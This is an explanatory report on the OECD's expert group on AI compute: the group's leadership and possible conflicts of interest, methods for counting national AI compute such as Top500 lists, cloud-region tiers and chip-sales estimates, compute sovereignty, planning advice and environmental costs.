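The concern about Strier's role goes beyond his employer's interest in selling chips, because his own job at Nvidia was dealing with governments. The OECD's *Keith Strier*, a speaker biography, describes him as co-chair of the expert group and head of a programme "assisting governments to acquire the AI infrastructure they need". NVIDIA's *Keith Strier*, a page on the company's site, describes him as responsible for its "strategic and commercial engagements with foreign governments" and lists his OECD post among his policy roles.

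Nvidia's interest in these customers later became very public. In November 2023 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Paris audience that every country needed to build "sovereign AI", according to Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*. By 2025 Nvidia counted at least 20 countries pursuing the idea, according to The Economist's *Nvidia’s lucrative new Artificial Intelligence customers are foreign governments*. When Huang criticised Britain for lacking its own infrastructure, Dale (2025), in *Sovereign AI in 2025*, called the remark "somewhat self-serving", because Britain would surely fill most of the gap with Nvidia's chips. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) warns more generally that companies selling sovereignty as a product may end up defining what it means.

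The usual reply is that the OECD needed industry's help. In its blueprint, the OECD explains that a handful of hardware, software and cloud companies dominate the market, that some of them regard figures on supply and demand as commercially sensitive, and that progress would require their co-operation. Strier also had relevant experience. Before joining Nvidia, he led AI work at the consulting firm Ernst & Young, where he advised dozens of national governments.

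This is a good reason to have companies in the group, but a weaker one for having a chip seller lead it, because an expert can explain how accelerators work without helping to set the agenda. The companies' presence also didn't open up their data. The blueprint relied on public sources, interviews, a survey and the group's own expertise, and the 2025 working paper relied on what providers show to the public. The companies probably improved the group's technical understanding, but the OECD still had to work around their secrecy.

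There is no evidence that Strier steered the advice in Nvidia's favour, and some of it would reduce demand for chips. In the OECD's article on measuring compute, members of the task force recommended smaller training data sets and fewer training runs. OECD staff led the drafting of the blueprint, and a committee of governments approved it.

The choice of question could still have introduced a bias. Asking whether a country has enough compute invites the answer that it needs more. Almost any way of getting more was good for Nvidia, the main supplier, since a government supercomputer and a cloud provider would both probably use its chips. The task force could have given equal attention to how much existing compute sat idle, or to whether the money would do more good if spent on training people. The blueprint does give these questions some attention by including utilisation and skills among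 its indicators.

The OECD's current rules address such conflicts, though not very strictly. Under the terms of reference, experts should avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. If one arises, they have "the option to recuse themselves" from the discussion, and the organisation handles each case individually. The rules also call for a balance of government, business and civil society among the co-chairs. The three co-chairs of early 2023 would not have met this standard, since two were from companies, one was from government and none were from civil society.

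Strier has since moved to AMD, a rival chip maker, where he is in charge of global AI markets. His profile on the OECD's site still lists him as a member of the Expert Group on AI Compute. It also lists him as co-chair, but under the group's old name, so that part may be out of date.

### Motives that the founding documents leave out

There are other plausible explanations for why the OECD acted in 2020, but the evidence for them is indirect.

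Rivalry between the United States and China is the most obvious possible reason. Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race* traces the desire for self-sufficiency in AI to the trade war that began in 2018 and to fears that a conflict over Taiwan, where many of the chips are made, would disrupt supply. The timing fits, and Strier's phrase "digital sovereignty" suggests similar concerns. But neither the concept note nor his process note mentions China, Taiwan or export controls. The omission doesn't prove much either way, because the OECD works by consensus and has good reason to leave geopolitics out of a technical proposal.

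The global chip shortage is a weaker explanation because it became a prominent political issue mainly in early 2021, several months after the concept note was written. Supply problems do appear in later documents. In its article, the task force observed that supercomputer suppliers operate in concentrated markets and that most are based outside the countries that use their machines. The OECD's blueprint discusses semiconductor bottlenecks and recommends mapping supply chains. The shortage may therefore have influenced what the task force studied, but probably not the decision to create it.

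Nvidia may also have suggested the project. Strier's interest was on record before the task force existed. But the OECD may equally have had the idea first and then looked for someone who knew the hardware. The concept note is consistent with both accounts.

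## How is a country's AI compute counted?

There is no agreed way to add up a country's AI compute. Partial counts can rank the same countries in opposite orders, because one covers scientific supercomputers, another the places where customers can rent chips suitable for AI, and a third the companies that own the chips. Even a single list of supercomputers can rank countries differently by number of machines and by speed. In November 2022, China was well ahead of the United States in number of supercomputers but had only a quarter of the American share of total computing speed.

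### The OECD's definition

The OECD's expert group spent much of its first year deciding what to count. Between April 2021 and April 2022 it held eight meetings, interviewed more than 25 experts and ran a survey. The OECD then defined AI compute as "one or more stacks of hardware and software" that are "used to support specialised AI workloads and applications in an efficient manner".

A count of chips sold would include ten thousand GPUs in a warehouse, but those GPUs are not yet AI compute because they work only with the other layers of the stack.

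The phrase "specialised AI workloads" distinguishes AI compute from computing in general. A bank's payment servers, for example, are compute, but they were not designed for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks.

"In an efficient manner" refers to time and energy. Almost any computer can run a small neural network given enough time, so without this condition the definition would cover nearly every machine in a country. But the OECD sets no threshold for efficiency, so it is unclear whether a ten-year-old GPU still qualifies.

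The definition describes a kind of equipment but gives no unit for measuring it. The OECD has a separate, much broader term for the national total, "national AI compute capacity", which covers all the resources that can support AI development and use in pursuit of national policy goals. This second definition doesn't mention territory or ownership, so a ministry that rents GPUs in a neighbouring country could argue that they count towards its own country's total.

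### Why the count is difficult

The OECD left open whether a country's domestic compute includes machines on its territory that a foreign company or government owns, or machines abroad that the country relies on. Joint projects are also hard to assign to one country. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists the supercomputer LUMI under Finland, where it is located, but LUMI is part of EuroHPC, the joint European programme, and researchers from other countries also use it.

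Owners also use the same machines for AI and for other work. Google estimated that machine learning took less than 15 per cent of its energy use from 2019 to 2021. A large cloud provider estimated that its business customers spent 7 to 10 per cent of their computing budgets on AI. About 60 per cent of that AI spending went on machines with accelerators and 40 per cent on machines with ordinary processors. These figures predate the boom in generative AI, and AI's share of computing is surely higher now. At the time, counting whole data centres would have overstated AI compute several times over, while counting only accelerators would have missed about two-fifths of those customers' AI spending.

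Commercial secrecy is the best-known obstacle, since cloud companies don't publish how many chips they have at each site. Better disclosure by suppliers would still leave gaps, because many users don't know how much compute they have. The OECD's 2022 survey was aimed at people who knew something about AI compute and drew 118 complete responses. Only 27 per cent of respondents said they measured their capacity, while 22 per cent used some metrics but not regularly, 31 per cent did not measure it, and 20 per cent did not know. A national survey of ordinary firms would probably get worse answers.

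Devices outside data centres are hard to count usefully. Suppose ten million people own phones that can each do 10¹³ operations per second. Together, the phones would nominally match 100,000 H100s, a common Nvidia GPU that does about 10¹⁵ operations per second. But the phones cannot exchange results quickly enough to train a large model together, so including them in a national total would be misleading. Excluding them is also slightly inaccurate, because they do run trained models. VentureBeat reported in 2021 that the OECD task force had chosen to exclude both these devices and military AI. Omitting military AI probably matters more for the largest powers, and no international statistical body is likely to correct the omission.

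The OECD considered two ways around these problems. The first is to add up the measured performance of every system in a country, and the obvious source for this is the Top500 list of supercomputers. The second is to sort systems into broad classes and count how many a country has in each, which is less precise but easier for a minister to understand. The OECD's later work on cloud computing is closer to the second approach.

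### The Top500 list of November 2022

The Top500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. Taking part is voluntary, and computers of any design can qualify. Owners run a test called Linpack, in which the machine solves a large set of linear equations, and submit the speed it reached.

The OECD used the November 2022 list as a rough proxy for the compute divide. Thirty-four economies had at least one machine on it. These were the leaders by each measure:

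| | Machines | Share of machines | Share of total performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 162 | 32% | 11% |
| United States | 127 | 25% | 44% |
| Japan | 31 | 6% | 13% |

The order changes because counting machines leaves out differences in their speed. Dividing each country's share of performance by its number of machines shows that the average American machine was about five times as fast as the average Chinese one, and the average Japanese machine about six times as fast.

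A few very large computers account for much of this. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran at about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which was 23 per cent of the list's total performance and twice that of all 162 Chinese machines combined. Japan's Fugaku alone had about 9 per cent of the total, and without it Japan would have been well behind China.

Summed performance is the better of the two measures, but the OECD warns against relying on it. Ten supercomputers with the same combined speed as one larger machine are not equivalent to it, because a single job cannot run across all ten. This limit matters a great deal for training one large model, though it may not matter for a university system with many small projects.

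Neither measure shows capacity for AI. Linpack uses 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than AI training needs, and some machines speed up much more than others when they switch to lower precision. The Top500's organisers publish a separate ranking for mixed precision. In the June 2026 lists, LineShine, a new machine in Shenzhen, was the fastest in the world on Linpack and sixteen times as fast as CHIE-4, a system of the Japanese company SoftBank. On the mixed-precision test, LineShine ranked fourth and was only 2.4 times as fast as CHIE-4. CHIE-4 uses recent Nvidia accelerators, whereas LineShine's entry lists processors but no accelerators.

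The list also omits most of the machines that matter for AI. Microsoft has a cloud system in the top ten, but companies have little reason to take a valuable cluster out of service for a physics-style benchmark, or to tell competitors how fast it is. According to The Next Platform (2025), the list does not cover all of high-performance computing either. Nor does a machine's ranking show whether it is used for AI, since it might spend all year running weather models.

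### How China dropped down the list

China had 162 supercomputers on the TOP500 list in November 2022. By June 2026 it had 30, behind the United States with 162, Japan with 44 and Germany with 41, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). In November 2026 it had 18 and ranked seventh, while the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

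Chinese owners probably stopped submitting results, since it is very unlikely that they scrapped nine-tenths of their supercomputers in four years. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that LineShine was the country's first listing in three years. The speed needed for a place on the list also kept rising, so older machines dropped off even if they were still running. China lost twelve places between June and November 2026, although only 27 new systems joined the list.

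LineShine's arrival distorted the figures in the other direction. It ran at 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, nearly 12 per cent of the June 2026 total of 18.7 × 10¹⁸. This one machine gave China about the same share of performance as 162 machines had in 2022. TOP500 (2026) reported no other large system from China in November.

This affects statistics that other organisations build on the list. The World Bank's *Compute* reports that high-income countries hosted 86 per cent of the listed machines and 97 per cent of their capacity in June 2025. A year later, LineShine alone was enough to lower that share of capacity to 88 per cent at most, because China is a middle-income country. The main change was that one centre in Shenzhen had submitted a result, but anyone comparing the two years would see a large shift towards poorer countries.

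Experts quoted by The Express Tribune thought the result was better evidence of China's wish to show self-sufficiency than of its position in AI. They seem to be right, because the machine uses chips designed in China and did worst on the test most relevant to AI.

The list may also be becoming a poorer guide to where new hardware goes. It added 27 systems in November 2026, the fewest in its history. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centres taking up much of the hardware.

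### Counting cloud regions

Lehdonvirta and colleagues avoided the problem of voluntary submissions by looking at what cloud companies offer for rent. A company that wants customers has to tell them where its data centres are and which chips they can use there. The method has five steps:

1. Choose the major public cloud providers. The full method covers nine, which together account for over 70 per cent of world spending on public cloud.
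2. List every cloud region these providers operate, with its location.
3. Record which types of accelerator a customer can rent in each region, using the providers' websites and customer interfaces.
4. Sort the accelerators by whether they are suitable for training advanced models or only for running finished ones.
5. Add up the results by country, and place each country in one of three groups: those with compute for training, those with compute only for deployment, and those with neither.

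A 2023 pilot counted the cloud regions of six providers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. According to the OECD, it found 187 regions in 39 economies, including 101 regions in OECD countries. Thirteen of the OECD's 38 members hosted chips suitable for both developing and deploying advanced AI, and four more hosted chips suitable only for deployment. The other 21 hosted no public cloud compute for AI from these providers.

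That last figure is striking for a group of mostly rich countries, but the 21 countries could still have had AI compute in government supercomputers, university clusters, private data centres or smaller cloud companies, none of which the pilot covered. Their residents could also rent chips in another country, often with a delay of only a few hundredths of a second. The pilot shows where the big providers had put AI chips, which depends on customers, electricity and land as well as on government action.

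*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), a paper on managing such infrastructure, calls the three groups the "Compute North", the "Compute South" and the "Compute Desert". These labels are a little misleading, because a country can move out of the "Compute Desert" when a single company installs one kind of chip there.

This is still an improvement on the Top500 for AI policy. It covers hardware that a start-up or university can rent, it distinguishes between chips by their use in AI, and anyone with an internet connection can check it. It is also cheap, but it gives no quantities.

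### Availability zones and chip tiers

The OECD has since automated the method and made it more detailed. Software now queries each provider's programming interface, the channel through which customers' own software orders machines, and retrieves the available chips. It does this for each availability zone instead of each region. The OECD places every chip in one of four tiers:

| Tier | Training | Fine-tuning | Inference | Examples |
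|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nvidia H100, Google TPU v5p |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Nvidia V100, Nvidia L4 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | Nvidia T4, Amazon Inferentia |
| 4 | No | No | No | Nvidia Tesla P100 |

The OECD grades each zone by its best chip, so a zone with one type of Tier 1 chip and five types of Tier 3 chip is a Tier 1 zone. Zones without any GPU form a fifth category. The OECD then calculates the share of a country's zones in each tier and counts how many zones offer each model of chip.

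Grading a location by its best chip is useful for telling whether anyone could train a model there at all, but it doesn't show how large a model they could train or how many people could do so at once.

Suppose two invented countries have one availability zone each, with a single H100 in country A's zone and 100,000 in country B's. Their scores are identical because each has one Tier 1 zone and 100 per cent of its zones in the top tier. Repeating the pretraining of Beam would take about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 30 per cent utilisation, an H100 does about 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so country B would need around 33 hours and country A about 380 years, even ignoring that the model would not fit on one chip.

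A zone with a few hundred top chips and a zone with tens of thousands count the same under the indicator, and both sizes are realistic. A zone with one GPU would also count the same, but no cloud company would open one that small.

Using the share of zones in Tier 1 also gives odd results. A country whose only zone is in Tier 1 scores 100 per cent, while a country with twenty of its forty zones in Tier 1 scores 50. If a provider then opens an ordinary zone for storing files in the second country, that country's score falls, although it has lost nothing. The number of Tier 1 zones is safer to compare than the percentage, though it still isn't a measure of compute.

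The tiers are judgements about what is useful today. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, which the OECD now classes as unsuitable for training. Tier 1 includes the A100, which dates from 2020 and has about a seventh of the rated speed of the GPUs that trained Beam. If the OECD moves the A100 down a tier, some countries could drop out of the top group even if their hardware stayed the same. If it doesn't, the top tier will cover an ever wider range of hardware. The current list also places one chip, Google's TPU v3, in two tiers.

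The automated count covers seven providers so far: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. Huawei, which was in the pilot, is due to be added later, along with Oracle and CoreWeave, an American company that specialises in renting out GPUs. The results are therefore not comparable with those of 2023. A country that relied on Huawei might appear to have lost compute because Huawei is not yet counted.

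The most useful published global figures come from a closely related 2025 count of nine providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported 225 cloud regions, 132 of them with AI accelerators. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. The United States and China host nearly half of the AI-ready regions, according to OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country*.

All these counts cover public cloud and exclude government machines, although the task force had first planned to start with government machines and leave out public cloud. The exclusion is odd for an organisation that advises governments on public investment. JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, is one of the five fastest in the world and contains Nvidia accelerators. The OECD's indicator does not count it, so doubling its size would not change Germany's score.

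The change did settle one early concern, raised by VentureBeat, about how the task force would treat ventures that mixed state-backed business with public cloud, such as the 2020 agreement between Google Cloud and Saudi Aramco, the state-owned oil company. Under the new method, a Google zone in Saudi Arabia counts as Saudi compute, whoever paid for it.

### Three levels of compute sovereignty

Whether that zone is Saudi in any stronger sense is a separate question. The nine-provider count comes from Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), who in *AI Compute Sovereignty* divide the question of who has compute into three:

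- How much AI compute is on the country's territory?
- What is the nationality of the companies that own the data centres?
- What is the nationality of the companies that supply the accelerators?

Each level involves a different kind of control. A government can inspect and regulate a building on its own soil. The provider's home government has power over the company. For example, the United States and China both have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad. The chip supplier's government can restrict future sales, which would leave existing machines running but make it hard to replace or expand them.

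The same machine often counts towards different countries at different levels. LineShine is Chinese at all three. JUPITER is on German territory and has European public owners, but depends on an American company for its accelerators. An Amazon data centre in South Africa with Nvidia chips is South African only by territory.

Thirty-three countries pass the territorial test, but many do so because a foreign company chose to build there, so the figure seems to overstate how many have sovereignty over their compute. Europe has its own providers, such as the French company OVHcloud, but the 2025 paper found that they were not significant globally, though they had some importance within their region.

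The third level is narrower still. The OECD's top tier has nineteen entries, of which American companies designed eighteen and the other is from Tencent. The tier lists chip models available to rent from seven providers and doesn't measure market share. It leaves out Huawei's accelerators, so it understates China's position. For most other countries, it probably gives a fair picture of the choices available.

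Projects that governments describe as sovereign have the same dependence. CNAS tracks more than 170 of them, and over three-fifths disclose a foreign partner. Four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all the projects have a known American partner. The true share may be higher, since some governments do not disclose who is involved.

Failing one of these tests is not necessarily a problem for a country, since most countries also import their aircraft and medical scanners. The three levels are more useful for showing a government which risk its spending reduces. For example, a subsidy for an American cloud company's new data centre improves a country's position on the first level but not on the other two.

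### Estimates of quantity

Epoch AI estimates how much compute countries have, in part by collecting public information on individual clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* used a dataset of 500 clusters and found that about 75 per cent of their combined performance was in the United States and 15 per cent in China in early 2025. But the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world total and depended on what companies and governments chose to reveal.

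The other approach starts from sales. Epoch AI uses company accounts and other public evidence to estimate how many chips each designer has sold and who bought them. It converts the different chip models into H100 equivalents so that they can be added together. This approach covers much more of the market, because a chip designer has to report its revenue even if its customers keep their data centres secret. Epoch AI used it to estimate that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

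The two countries' positions vary a good deal between these measures:

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Top500, share of machines, November 2022 | 25% | 32% |
| Top500, share of performance, November 2022 | 44% | 11% |
| Top500, share of machines, November 2026 | 33% | 4% |
| Known AI supercomputers, share of performance, early 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |
| AI chips by nationality of owner, end of 2025 | at least 71% | just over 5% |

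The fall from 15 to 5 per cent in the last two rows mostly reflects different samples rather than a change over time. Counting smuggled and rented chips would probably put the share of compute that Chinese companies can use above 5 per cent, but outsiders cannot say by how much.

The sales data also show that the Top500 includes little of the world's AI hardware. In January 2026 the world had the equivalent of 15 million H100s, or about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The 500 listed supercomputers reached 18.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 64 bits that June. CHIE-4 was 24 times faster in mixed precision than at 64 bits, the largest gain in the top ten of that ranking. Even if every machine on the list gained as much, which is far too generous an assumption, all 500 together would have only about 3 per cent of the speed of the world's AI chips. The comparison is rough because it sets test results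 against rated speeds, but no reasonable correction would close the gap.

Sales data have a serious weakness for national statistics because they count chips under the owner's country, not the country where the chips are located. A GPU that Microsoft runs in Norway is part of the American total. The OECD's cloud data show where compute is located but not how much there is. A government cannot learn from either source how many AI chips are on its territory, and combining them would require companies to say how they distribute their chips between sites.

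Estimating compute from electricity data may avoid this problem. The OECD hopes to add estimates of energy consumption and data centre capacity to its cloud data. The world's 15 million H100 equivalents needed a little over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 700 watts each, so a 100-megawatt AI data centre could run about 140,000 of them. Power connections are difficult to hide, and grid operators already keep records of them. But the method works only if a site is known to be used for AI and is already full of chips, and the number of chips per megawatt changes with each new generation of hardware.

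## What did the OECD group advise on capacity and environmental cost?

The OECD's February 2023 blueprint is mainly a list of questions for governments to work through when planning national compute, with almost no figures to indicate what a good answer would be. Three months earlier, the OECD had published a companion report on the environmental impact of AI compute, but it found very little data specific to AI.

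### Capacity, effectiveness and resilience

The OECD divides a national compute plan into three parts. Capacity is how much compute a country has and needs, effectiveness is how well people can use it, and resilience is whether the supply is secure and sustainable.

The OECD group advised governments to start with supply by listing the clusters, cloud services and devices in the country, then estimating how much of this can run AI and how much of it people can actually get. Governments would also find out which ministries, companies and researchers need compute, and for what kind of AI. They would then forecast supply and demand, including how much of the present stock will soon be obsolete, and keep monitoring both.

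Forecasting is probably the hardest step, and the OECD notes that few national strategies try to forecast demand. A forecast from early 2022 would almost certainly have missed the boom that followed ChatGPT's release that November.

The OECD considers effectiveness under four headings, and says that even state-of-the-art machines can go to waste if any of the four is missing. "People" means engineers who can configure the hardware and keep it running. "Policy" covers laws and red tape, and here the OECD suggests that governments consider subsidising powerful laptops for students and researchers. "Innovation" is research that may change which hardware is worth buying. "Access" covers price and usage rights, since a start-up can't benefit from a cluster that only one physics department may book.

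Resilience includes security, sovereignty and sustainability. A government considers where its compute is, who owns it, whether the supply chain would survive a shock, and whether attackers could disable it. The OECD suggests that compute could count as sovereign if domestic law applies to it. This roughly matches the territorial level of compute sovereignty, which is the easiest to reach. For sustainability, a government considers energy, water, carbon emissions and the electricity grid.

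### Scaling up and scaling out

A government also has to decide what kind of compute to fund. Scaling up means investing in a few large systems that can train the biggest models, in order to lead in a field such as precision medicine or self-driving vehicles. Scaling out means investing in many smaller systems for teaching and ordinary research, in order to spread AI through the economy.

The OECD's examples of scaling out are Thailand and Indonesia, where universities have installed small clusters with government support. It gives no sizes, costs or results for these clusters, so the examples don't show that scaling out works. Thailand also hasn't relied on small clusters alone, since the OECD lists its national supercomputer centre, which dates from 2019, elsewhere in the blueprint.

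On hardware alone, one large cluster is more flexible than several small ones. A cluster of 500 GPUs can serve fifty small projects at once, but ten campus clusters of 50 cannot together train one large model. The case for scaling out depends more on people. Students learn to run a cluster by having one nearby, and a university with its own cluster doesn't have to compete with a national laboratory for time. But ten clusters need ten sets of staff, which a country short of engineers may not have.

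### An invented country

Suppose a middle-income country has good mobile networks but few data centres or engineers, much like the OECD's sample profile of an emerging economy. In its AI strategy, the country promises a language model in the national language, a service that identifies crop diseases from farmers' photographs, and AI courses at universities. The quantities and prices below are invented.

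The government counts 60 GPUs at three universities, plus a weather-service supercomputer without accelerators. No cloud provider rents out AI chips in the country, but one does in a neighbouring state. The university GPUs are in use only 40 per cent of the time because each department keeps its own GPUs, which leaves about 315,000 GPU-hours idle each year.

Officials then estimate demand:

| Need | Assumption | GPU-hours a year |
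|---|---|---|
| Research | 300 people, 1,000 hours each | 300,000 |
| Crop-disease service | 20 GPUs running day and night | 175,000 |
| Courses | 2,000 students, 40 hours each | 80,000 |
| Language model | As much training as the Romanian models Neurograf, and nine times that for experiments | 80,000 |
| Total | | 635,000 |

Whether to rent or build depends on how busy the machines would be. Say that renting costs $3 per GPU-hour, and that owning a GPU costs $16,000 a year once its share of the purchase price, building, staff and electricity is included. The break-even point is then:

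$16,000 ÷ ($3 × 8,760 hours in a year) ≈ 61 per cent

Owning a GPU is cheaper than renting only if it is in use for more than 61 per cent of the year. The crop-disease service runs all the time, so the government should buy its 20 GPUs, at $320,000 a year instead of about $526,000 in rent. Research comes in bursts, and the universities use their existing GPUs only 40 per cent of the time, which suggests that new ones would often stand idle too. The government should therefore rent for research and for the language model, at about $1.1 million a year. The courses can use the idle university GPUs if the departments agree to a shared booking system.

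This costs just under $1.5 million a year, compared with $1.9 million for renting everything. Building enough to meet all demand would cost about $2.9 million if the new machines were also in use 40 per cent of the time.

A government might buy more GPUs than the calculation alone justifies, and accept the extra cost, because it worries about the risks of renting. The rent is probably payable in dollars, the neighbouring state could restrict access, and hospital records might not be allowed to leave the country.

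The blueprint is useful here because the ministry might never have found the idle GPUs without the stocktaking, and might have bought a supercomputer without the questions about use. But the result depends heavily on assuming 1,000 hours per researcher. At 3,000 hours, total demand nearly doubles, and the blueprint doesn't help the ministry decide which figure is right.

### Questions without thresholds

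The three parts contain about sixty bullet points of questions, and none includes a number. For example, the OECD asks whether a country has enough skilled people but doesn't say how many engineers a cluster of a given size needs. It also asks whether the grid can support future compute, without saying how much spare power would be enough.

An annex lists possible indicators, such as the share of capacity in use, the hourly price of rented compute and the number of graduates in relevant subjects, but it doesn't give target levels for them. A government could improve one indicator, the number of compute initiatives mentioned in national AI plans, just by editing its plan.

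The OECD's reason for not setting a target is that needs differ between countries, so the best approach depends on context. Changing technology is another good reason, since a target set in numbers of chips in 2023 would be out of date by now. Politics may also have played a part, because governments that approve a document by consensus are unlikely to include a standard that some of them would fail.

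Still, some thresholds would have remained useful. A government could ask how long researchers wait for machine time, or what share of approved projects get none. A country needs more compute if the queue is months long and the machines are always busy, but it probably needs something else if they are idle. Without such tests, two advisers could apply the blueprint to the same country and reach opposite conclusions, and a minister who already wanted a supercomputer could find support for it.

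The OECD also describes existing and planned government programmes. Chile had a national laboratory for high-performance computing, Colombia was setting up a supercomputing network open to public bodies and companies, and Serbia planned a platform that certain institutions and firms could use on request. Most of these programmes were for science in general.

### Why climate entered the remit

The group had "Climate" in its name by September 2022, when the OECD's digital committee approved the environmental report. *Measuring the Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Compute and Applications* (2022) attributes the work mainly to demand from governments, which increasingly wanted to know how much energy and water large AI models used but had no standard indicators. The OECD also had earlier commitments to draw on. Its members had agreed in 2010 to encourage comparable measures of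 the environmental effects of information technology, and its 2019 AI Principles call for benefits to "people and the planet".

Giving both subjects to one group was practical because an inventory of a country's compute is also the first step towards estimating the environmental footprint of its AI. Nobody can estimate how much electricity that AI uses without knowing what machines the country has.

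Experts from GPAI, then still separate from the OECD, helped with the report through a project on responsible AI and the environment. According to the OECD's *Can AI help save the planet?*, the report was launched at COP27, the UN climate conference of November 2022.

### Direct effects

The report follows computing hardware through four stages: production, transport, operation and disposal.

Producing computing hardware involves mining, refining and chip manufacture, which can pollute soil and groundwater and use a lot of water. One estimate cited by the OECD attributed about 15 per cent of data centres' greenhouse gas emissions in 2015 to production. This share rises as data centres switch to cleaner electricity, and some researchers think it could eventually exceed 80 per cent. Meta's accounts show a similar shift, with emissions from suppliers and other parts of its value chain rising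 from 44 per cent of the company's total in 2017 to 99 per cent in 2020, probably because it bought more clean power. A government that looked only at electricity would therefore have missed nearly all of Meta's emissions in 2020.

Transport matters little, at under 5 per cent of an AI system's lifetime emissions in the few available estimates.

Operation is the best-documented stage. Data centres used an estimated 200 to 250 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2020, about 1 per cent of the world total. Consumption had hardly grown in the previous decade. One study found that more efficient hardware and a shift of work to very large, well-run sites kept the increase to 6 per cent between 2010 and 2018, even though the computing done in data centres rose by 550 per cent.

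Even these figures are uncertain. A Chinese state research institute estimated that China's data centres alone used 200 TWh of electricity in 2020, which is hard to reconcile with a world total of 200 to 250 TWh. The Chinese figure may include mobile networks or bitcoin mining, or the world figure may be too low.

National averages also hide local strain. Many American companies have their European data centres in Ireland, where these centres used 11 per cent of metered electricity in 2021.

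The industry's usual measure of efficiency, power usage effectiveness, is the total electricity a data centre uses divided by the amount that reaches the computers. The Lefdal Mine Datacenter in Norway, which is cooled with sea water, guarantees a ratio of 1.15, meaning that cooling and other overheads add 15 per cent to the electricity the computers use. The ratio is helpful, but it doesn't show whether the computers are doing useful work, so a data centre full of idle servers can still score very well.

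Claims about renewable energy need similar care. Since 2017 Google has bought as much renewable electricity each year as it consumes, but its data centres still draw on fossil fuels when there is little wind or sun. By 2030 it aims to match its use hour by hour.

Data centres use water for cooling, and the power stations that supply them use more. In the United States, the total was less than 1 per cent of water consumption, but many data centres are in the dry western states. Only a third to a half of operators compiled figures on their water use.

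Discarded computing and communications equipment makes up about 12 million tonnes of waste a year, a quarter of all electronic waste. Much of it ends up in developing countries, which have the least AI compute. Nobody knows how much of this waste comes from AI hardware.

### Indirect effects and missing data

Indirect effects come from how people use AI. It can help grid operators balance supply and demand or reduce the energy needed for cooling, but it can also help companies find oil and gas or persuade shoppers to buy more.

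These effects could be larger than the direct ones, but the evidence is much worse. The OECD cites consulting firms' forecasts that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 4 per cent by 2030, by 5 to 10 per cent by 2030, or by 16 per cent by 2025. The firms often do not publish their methods, and they sell advice on adopting AI. Rebound effects may also reduce the savings, because people use more of something when greater efficiency makes it cheaper.

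The OECD found AI-specific indicators only for the operation stage, and mainly for energy and emissions. The data on production, transport and disposal cover computing equipment in general. The OECD recommended common standards, more data collection by statistical offices and companies, and separate estimates for AI. It also recommended looking at effects beyond energy and carbon, and involving emerging economies more, since experts from rich countries had done most of the work.

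The ITU's *Measuring what matters* (2025) reviewed later methods and still found large inconsistencies between them and widespread reliance on indirect estimates of energy use.

### Data-centre electricity since 2022

Data centres' electricity use is now rising. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that works within the OECD's framework, estimates that they used 485 TWh in 2025, about twice the estimates for 2020. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026, consumption rose by 17 per cent in 2025, and by 50 per cent at AI-focused data centres. The agency expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3 per cent of world electricity demand. The highest forecast for 2030 in the OECD's report was 783 TWh.

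Data centres' share of world electricity consumption is still small, at about 1.7 per cent in 2025, based on the total of 28,600 TWh in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026). Much of that was not for AI. At a little over 10 gigawatts, the world's AI chips would use about 90 TWh in a full year, less than a fifth of what data centres used in 2025. This estimate is rough, and the need to make it shows that the OECD's complaint about missing data still holds.

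The IEA also reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. But generating video or running an agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Efficiency roughly kept pace with demand in the 2010s, but it no longer does, even though it is improving faster than before.

The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption by 2035 if companies and governments overcame the barriers to adopting them. It also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in the same year. If both estimates are about right, these indirect effects could cancel out, or AI could raise or lower energy use overall.

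### More compute or a smaller footprint?

Within three months, the same OECD committee approved one report to help countries plan for more compute and another warning about compute's environmental effects.

The OECD deals with the conflict mainly through efficiency. Both reports recommend reusing trained models where possible and running data centres on renewable energy. They also argue that AI must be "part of the solution" to climate change, which makes some of the footprint acceptable. In the blueprint, sustainability is one heading under resilience, with four of the roughly 60 bullet points. None of the four addresses whether a country should decide against a project because of its environmental impact.

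UNESCO went further in its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. As the OECD notes, UNESCO advised governments not to use AI systems whose negative effects on the environment are disproportionate. "Disproportionate" is open to wide interpretation, but the advice does make environmental harm a possible reason to reject a system.

The conflict is more serious for larger projects. The invented country's 635,000 GPU-hours would take about 0.44 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, less than a millionth of what the world's data centres used in 2025, so giving up that compute would do almost nothing for the climate. A single 100-megawatt data centre running at full power uses about 2,000 times as much electricity. A government that wants to attract several such centres faces a real trade-off, and Ireland's experience is more relevant to it than Thailand's.

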